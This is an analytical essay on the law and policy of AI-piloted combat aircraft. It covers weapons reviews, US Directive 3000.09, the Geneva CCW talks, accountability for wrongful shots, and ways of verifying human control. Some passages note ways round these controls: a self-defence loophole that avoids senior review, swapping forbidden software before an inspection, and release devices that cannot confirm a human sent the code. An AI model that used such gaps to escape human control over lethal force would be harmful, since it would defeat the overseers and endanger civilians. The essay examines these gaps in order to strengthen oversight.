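Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

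Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out these reviews. This weakens the claim that the duty is customary, since so many states that have accepted it appear not to perform it. The ICRC finds another basis in the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a state fields a weapon, but considers it narrower than the duty in Article 36, which already applies while the weapon is being studied.

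Buchan counts software as part of a weapon system when it is critical to an attack. A dogfighting agent that aims the gun and picks the moment to fire would therefore qualify, even though the gun does the damage, but software that only navigates home would not. If a person fires and the agent only manoeuvres, the agent might still count as a "means of warfare", which is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review such an agent.

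Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed in bad weather. For an agent, the conditions might be that it flies only in airspace without civil traffic and away from towns, and attacks only targets that a person has approved. A state that buys the agent must do its own review, even if the seller's government has already approved it.

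Test results alone may not satisfy a reviewer. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a neural network identifies targets correctly, its record may be "more luck than judgement". Even if an agent encountered 300 simulated airliners and fired at none of them, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, and that limit would apply only to airliners like those in the simulation.

Views differ on when a retrained weapon counts as new and needs another legal review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, and rejects the view that reviews must continue throughout a system's life. Australia plans to extend its reviews across the life of autonomous weapons. Khachatryan proposes a new review when, for example, a system is trained on new data, its software changes or it behaves unexpectedly in the field.

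A material change is hard to define for a learned agent, because any retraining might be one. One practical solution is to keep the software that controls what the agent may shoot separate from the policy that flies the aircraft. The reviewer can then list the behaviours the approval depends on, such as holding fire after losing track of a target, and have testers check them on every version. If a new version flies differently but passes those checks with the firing rules unchanged, a short review may be enough, but a change to the firing rules would need a full review.

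Mako calls a related approach "compliance by design" in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). Developers turn legal rules into technical limits, such as geographical boundaries and abort mechanisms, and keep records that reviewers can inspect. Mako reports that Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind propose actions but do not authorise lethal force themselves. In *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Mako warns that governments may be limited in how thoroughly they can examine companies' proprietary algorithms.

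### Whether air combat is an easier case

An agent that chose its own targets in a crowded city would face very hard legal judgements. There is a reasonable argument that air combat is easier:

1. Few civilians fly where fighters are fighting.
2. Enemy military aircraft are lawful targets because of what they are.
3. Sensors can tell them from other aircraft.
4. Shooting one down seldom harms civilians.
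5. A commander can therefore let an agent choose targets in the air and still obey the law.

Few civilians fly in most combat zones, but authorities do not always close the airspace in time. A US warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, and a missile destroyed a Malaysian one over eastern Ukraine in 2014. People fired both weapons, so these cases are also evidence that human control does not prevent every such mistake.

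Enemy fighters are lawful targets because of their status, which simplifies the decision to attack them. A civil aircraft that the enemy is using, for example to gather intelligence, may also become a lawful target, but deciding whether it has requires a judgement about what it is doing. An agent could avoid that judgement by never attacking aircraft of civil types, at some military disadvantage.

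Identification is the weakest premise. An enemy can jam sensors, send false codes or fly the same type of aircraft as the agent's own side. A camera can capture more identifying detail at 3,000 feet than at 20 miles, but close combat leaves much less time to use it. Harm to civilians is unlikely over open sea but quite possible over a city.

The argument therefore best supports permission under stated conditions, such as over the sea, in airspace known to be clear, against an aircraft type that no friendly force flies. It doesn't support a general permission for air combat.

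Lawyers also disagree about how reliable the agent must be. Critics say that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish targets reliably enough to comply with the principle of distinction. Wood (2026) replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this misunderstands the principle, which forbids combatants from targeting civilians or making indiscriminate attacks. Neither prohibition requires a weapon that never makes mistakes. But a commander who used an agent near airliners, knowing that it often mistook them for fighters, would have a poor legal defence.

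Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, reject a complete ban on autonomous weapons, partly because existing law controls their use. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, points to the thousands of air-to-air missiles that already guide themselves. Comparing a learned agent to these missiles is fair if a person has chosen the target it pursues, but the comparison is weaker if the agent chooses the target itself.

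### The moral objection to delegation

Some people object to letting software decide to kill even if it obeys every rule. They argue that taking a life is so serious that someone should consider the reasons for and against it. A policy that maps inputs to commands does not consider those reasons, so in their view leaving the decision to it wrongs the person killed, however accurate the shot. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president take a similar position in a joint statement that Task & Purpose quotes: "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions."

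One reply is that agents may get better results than pilots. Frank Kendall said that computers "don't get tired. They don't get scared" (Defense One, *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, 2024). After flying in the X-62A, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, although he also said there would always be human oversight (Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader*, 2024). If agents did make fewer wrongful attacks, requiring a human decision could lead to more innocent deaths. That would be a serious harm, but it wouldn't show that the original objection was mistaken, because the objection does not depend on error rates. The flight trials also haven't measured how often agents and pilots attack the wrong aircraft.

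Another reply is that a human pilot barely deliberates during a one-second gun shot, because the pilot or a commander decided earlier to attack that aircraft. If a person makes the same choice before the merge and software only times the shot, the objection is much weaker. Some of it remains, because a pilot can still hold fire for an unexpected reason. The objection is stronger when a commander approves an area rather than a target. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike.

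A third reply is that the opponent may be uncrewed. The objection does not apply to shooting down an aircraft with nobody aboard, although wreckage could still kill someone below. But it can be hard to know that an aircraft is empty. An FQ-44A has no cockpit, so its shape is good evidence. A VENOM F-16 has a pilot aboard even when an agent is flying it, and it looks much the same either way. A programme could let the agent choose targets only among types without cockpits, and require a person to approve any others. This would answer the objection in many fights, provided the agent could tell the types apart.

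Some lawyers give the moral objection legal force through the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties leave gaps. Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause to interpret other rules, but not treating it as a separate test that a weapon must pass.

### Who answers for a wrongful shot

If an operator approves an attack on an enemy fighter, but the agent briefly loses track of it and then shoots down an airliner, responsibility depends on what each party decided and knew.

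| Party | What it decided | When it could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where and when the agent fought | The legal review had ruled out using the agent near air routes |
| Operator | Which target to approve | The operator skipped a check, or ignored a warning with time to act |
| Developer | How to train and test the agent | The company knew about the tracking fault and hid it |
| State | Whether to field the agent | The attack broke the state's obligations, even if no one person is guilty |

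The law article *Automating the Right Stuff* states that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Investigators can judge the commander and operator by that standard. Proving a war crime is harder because it generally requires showing intent or knowledge, and an honest mistake may involve neither. The state can still be responsible for what its forces did. Domestic law determines whether the victims' families can sue the developer.

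Critics call the remaining problem a responsibility gap, where everyone may have acted carefully and the agent still did something nobody expected. In Airman Magazine's *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development*, James Valpiani said that the difficulty of predicting learned behaviour raises "really hard questions about trust and responsibility". The same gap can arise when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and armed forces already treat some of these cases as accidents. A learned agent widens the gap if its mistakes are harder to foresee, but a commander who knows that an agent is unpredictable also has a stronger duty to limit where it fights.

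The operator is the easiest person to blame but may have had the least control. Khachatryan expects supervisors' legal duties to grow as machines give them more time and information. That is reasonable for the minute before the merge, but it would be unfair for a shot fired a quarter of a second after the cue, because the programme's designers left no time to check it.

Investigators need records to tell these cases apart. Khachatryan proposes a tamper-evident log of the software version, the sensor data the pilot saw, the times of cues and warnings, and any human override. In the airliner example, the log would also need the agent's record of its target. Without that record, an investigator could not tell whether the operator had approved the airliner or the agent had switched to it afterwards.

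## Government rules and international negotiations on human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each government chooses, within the law of armed conflict, what a person must decide before an agent fires. The United States, which has flown most of the publicly known dogfighting agents, has published detailed rules on this.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy is based on Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the January 2023 revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* came out that summer. A newer text may since have replaced the 2023 revision, so a programme should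 check before relying on it.

The 2023 text sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system that an operator can watch and stop is called operator-supervised, but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may still track the target, guide the weapon and choose the moment to fire.

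An operator may select a single aircraft or a "specific target group", which the directive illustrates with a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Selecting the four fighters approaching from the north counts as selecting a target, but telling the agent to attack any fighter of that model does not, because a type of aircraft is not a specific target group.

Every system in either category must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The appropriate level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. A commander who studies an area and sends an agent to attack enemy fighters there could meet this standard without seeing the aircraft the agent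 shoots down.

### Whether a dogfighting jet needs senior review

Autonomous weapons normally need two approvals from senior officials in addition to the usual ones, the first before formal development and the second before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

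A programme may want to clear an uncrewed fighter, flown by a learned agent and armed with a gun and short-range missiles, for close combat. Whether it needs these approvals depends more on who picks the target than on the agent's flying.

| What the programme intends | Category in the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Practice fights without weapons | Outside the directive | No |
| An operator selects one aircraft or one flight, and software times the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
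| Software selects any enemy fighter in an approved area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software selects the target, an operator can veto, and missions include attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same, but only to defend uncrewed aircraft or a crewed aircraft nearby | Operator-supervised autonomous | Possibly not |
| The operator normally selects, but a second mode lets software do it | Autonomous | Yes |

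The second row matches the arrangement in which a person approves the target before the merge. This arrangement does not require senior review, but the directive's testing requirements and legal review still apply.

That row becomes uncertain once the fight begins. Just Security notes that if drones are sent to attack a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time they arrive, it is unclear whether they may then hunt for individual tanks. Aircraft scatter much faster. If an operator selects a flight of four and the agent loses one of them behind its tail, a fighter of the same type that appears a minute later may or may not belong to the flight. The case for calling a programme semi-autonomous is much stronger if it cancels the approval whenever the track breaks.

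The fifth row describes the most important loophole to examine. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging "materiel" (equipment) targets. A similar exemption covers defending crewed aircraft against attacks that leave little time to respond. A programme could argue that its jet dogfights only to protect itself or the fighter it escorts, and that an enemy aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside.

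However, the definition of "operator-supervised" requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A head-on gun pass is over before an operator could react to stop the shot. The programme would need to restrict the jet to slower engagements, have a person select the target, or go to senior review.

### What the reviewers must check

When a weapon needs review, officials must verify that its design limits engagements to the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot keep to these limits, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. A dogfighting agent can obey a map boundary, but asking for input takes time, and breaking off may expose the aircraft's tail. Reviewers should ask to see what happens while the agent waits for input or breaks off.

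Weapons must also work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and the testing must include analysis of unexpected behaviour. Fights against held-out pilots and specially trained adversaries would be direct evidence on this point. The directive sets no numerical standard. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable.

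A retrained agent needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Every new version needs fresh testing to show that critical safety features still work. Version 8 of an agent could therefore enter service under version 7's approval if the officials had approved a range of versions and the programme could show that version 8 fell within it.

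The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress must now be notified of any waiver within 30 days. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, but it may include a classified annex. A waiver could therefore exist without any public announcement.

Outsiders know little about how the review process has worked. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons after the 2023 revision. An absence of reviews might mean that every weapon so far was semi-autonomous or exempt, so it is not evidence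 that the process is strict or lax.

Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a means of stopping them, a manual-control fail-safe, and records of how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would assign testing of these weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

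The manual fail-safe is the hardest of these requirements to meet in a dogfight. A ground operator who takes over at the merge through a delayed link may be more dangerous than the agent. On a sensible reading, the fail-safe could stop the weapons and send the aircraft away without anyone having to steer it through the fight.

### The same words in other capitals

Other governments use similar phrases for different rules. The British policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British commander might therefore meet the requirement by choosing where and when an agent may attack, and which kinds of aircraft.

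At the Geneva talks in 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn during use in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording of China's paper appears to require, the ban would not cover any agent discussed so far. A dogfighting agent with frozen weights and a recall command lacks at least two of them, because it does not learn during use and can be stopped.

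Sweden, whose Gripen has flown with learned agents, joined Germany, France and four other European states in a two-tier proposal in 2022. The proposal would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. A commander who launches a jet into a chosen area still has some control over it, so the jet would be regulated rather than outlawed.

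| Position | Central phrase | Could an agent choose among enemy fighters in an approved area? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgment | Yes, normally after senior review |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Possibly, if limits set beforehand are enough |
| China | Ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Yes, if someone can stop it |
| Sweden and six others | Not completely outside human control | Possibly, under rules still to be agreed |

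American documents also differ from one another. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Grounding the fleet after a wrongful shot would count as corrective action, even if nobody had controlled the shot.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over the work in 2017. The group works on a "rolling text", a draft that changes as delegations comment on it. Decisions need consensus, so a single objection can block them.

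The May 2025 version of the draft covered weapons that can identify "and/or" select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. The "or" could change how a weapon used in a dogfight is classified. If an operator approves a fighter as a target at 20 miles and the agent has to identify it again after the merge, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US directive because a person selected the target. Under the draft, it might count as autonomous because software made the last identification before firing.

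At the group's March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). For a learned agent, such language would cover training as well as combat. A developer might have to show that someone considered which targets the reward function encourages the agent to attack.

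In air combat, the phrase can be read in opposite ways. One government could argue that a merge leaves time only for approval beforehand, which makes such approval appropriate to the context. Another could argue that nobody should send an agent into a context that leaves no time for control. The word "and" also raises the question of whether an agent may fight on after its link is jammed, since an operator who approved the target has exercised judgment but no longer has control.

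The draft went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference extended the experts' drafting until 2028. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that members did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol. They left the expert group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, 2026) presents this outcome as a path to an agreement, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) stresses that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler's reading is more useful to anyone building an agent today, because the decision creates no new duty.

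The deadlock persists even though AFP reports that a majority of states support a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to AFP, the reluctant states that have the technology include the United States and Russia.

Votes in the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, show the same pattern. In December 2023 the assembly passed Resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it passed Resolution 79/62 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, setting up consultations in New York. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved a further draft resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia in voting against.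 These resolutions are not legally binding, and states that voted for more talks have not committed to accepting a ban.

### The ICRC's limits, applied to a fighter

The ICRC proposed more specific rules in 2021. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature. The rules would also limit the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use, keep them away from civilians, and require supervision that allows people to intervene in time.

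An enemy fighter is a military object by nature, so a dogfighting agent would meet the limit on targets more easily than most autonomous weapons. The agent would aim at the aircraft, although there may be a pilot inside. The ban on targeting people would clearly protect a pilot who had ejected. A programme could restrict the agent to an area of open sea for twenty minutes.

Predictability is harder to achieve because nobody can foresee every turn a learned policy will make. Developers could reply that the effect that matters is which aircraft the agent shoots at, not how it turns. This is a good reply if separate, testable software controls the weapons, but not if the network that flies the aircraft also chooses the target.

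Timely intervention is the requirement an agent is most likely to break. A supervisor can call an agent back from a long chase but cannot stop a head-on gun shot in time. Under the ICRC's proposal, a programme might have to forbid those shots unless a person had already selected the target, because the weapon would then not be selecting it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

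An unwritten agreement can still be useful, for example as a basis for military officers to begin talks. But the word "involved" excludes very little, because a person decides to build the jet, load its weapons and send it into an area even if software chooses every target. To constrain a dogfighting agent, the two governments would have to agree on which decision a person makes and how late they may make it.

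### Three positions on what should come next

Supporters of binding rules want some uses prohibited and the rest limited by treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the US directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a policy, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Supporters can also point out that a treaty would be much harder to loosen than the directive, which a president ordered rewritten in 90 days in 2026 without needing any other country's agreement.

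The consensus rule in Geneva blocks these states, but they could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Such a treaty could still influence what allies buy and allow on their territory, but it would leave out the countries whose agents are most likely to meet in combat.

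The United States prefers national policy under existing law and does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper to the Geneva talks, it argued that automated identification and targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. National rules can also be more exact. The directive's requirement for tests against adaptive adversaries is more useful to an engineer than the term "context-appropriate". The weakness of national policy is that the same government writes it, grants the waivers and keeps the results secret.

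Others emphasise the drawbacks of restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that competitors might compel the United States to develop these weapons. The White House memorandum claims that rivals use theirs "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". For close combat, this argument is strong against requiring a person to approve every shot, but much weaker against requiring a person to select the target before the merge.

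Haste also carries risks. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Gallego warned that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, which gives an adversary a reason to provoke an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. An opponent who knows how to confuse an agent's tracking might gain more by causing one wrongful shot than by winning the dogfight.

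### Checking a rule that depends on software

Arms control usually relies on things inspectors can count or measure. Suppose an air force has 100 uncrewed jets and 5 carry forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 10 at random have a 42% chance of finding at least one, and repeated visits would raise that chance. But engineers could replace one agent with another on the X-62A in minutes. If the air force can replace the forbidden software before the inspectors reach the hangar, the chance falls to nearly zero, however many jets they examine.

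When an agent fires a third of a second after an enemy crosses its nose, an observer also cannot tell whether a person selected that enemy a minute earlier or software chose it on the spot. Experts still disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously in Libya. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to conclude that they had, but their manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

Some weapons can already do more than their users allow. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission under supervision but reportedly attacks only after an operator agrees. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon likewise depends on intent, since it covers weapons *intended* to attack only selected targets. An inspector can examine what a jet can do, but its intended use depends on orders and training that may change quickly.

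CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would rightly focus attention on that software, particularly if a computer on the ground picks targets for several jets. But it would also require a government to show its most secret software to a rival, which could use it to train an adversary against the agent.

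A more limited approach would keep the agent secret and put a separate device between it and the weapons. The device would release a weapon only after receiving a coded approval for a particular target, and the approval would expire after, say, two minutes. Inspectors could test and seal the device without seeing how the agent fights. However, the device would still depend on the aircraft's tracking to confirm that the target was the approved one. It also could not verify that a person, rather than another program, had sent the code, and the owner could remove it in a war.

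Records would help establish who sent the code. If a log showed one operator approving forty targets in a minute, it would be hard to believe that the operator had considered each one. The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection. Its proposed database of failures and near misses would let American officials look for such patterns, but a foreign government would have to trust that the logs were accurate.

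The developer is unlikely to act as an independent check. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. An ally buying the jet has more leverage before it signs the contract, when it could insist on testing the release device itself, reading a sample of the logs and repeating the tests after each software update.
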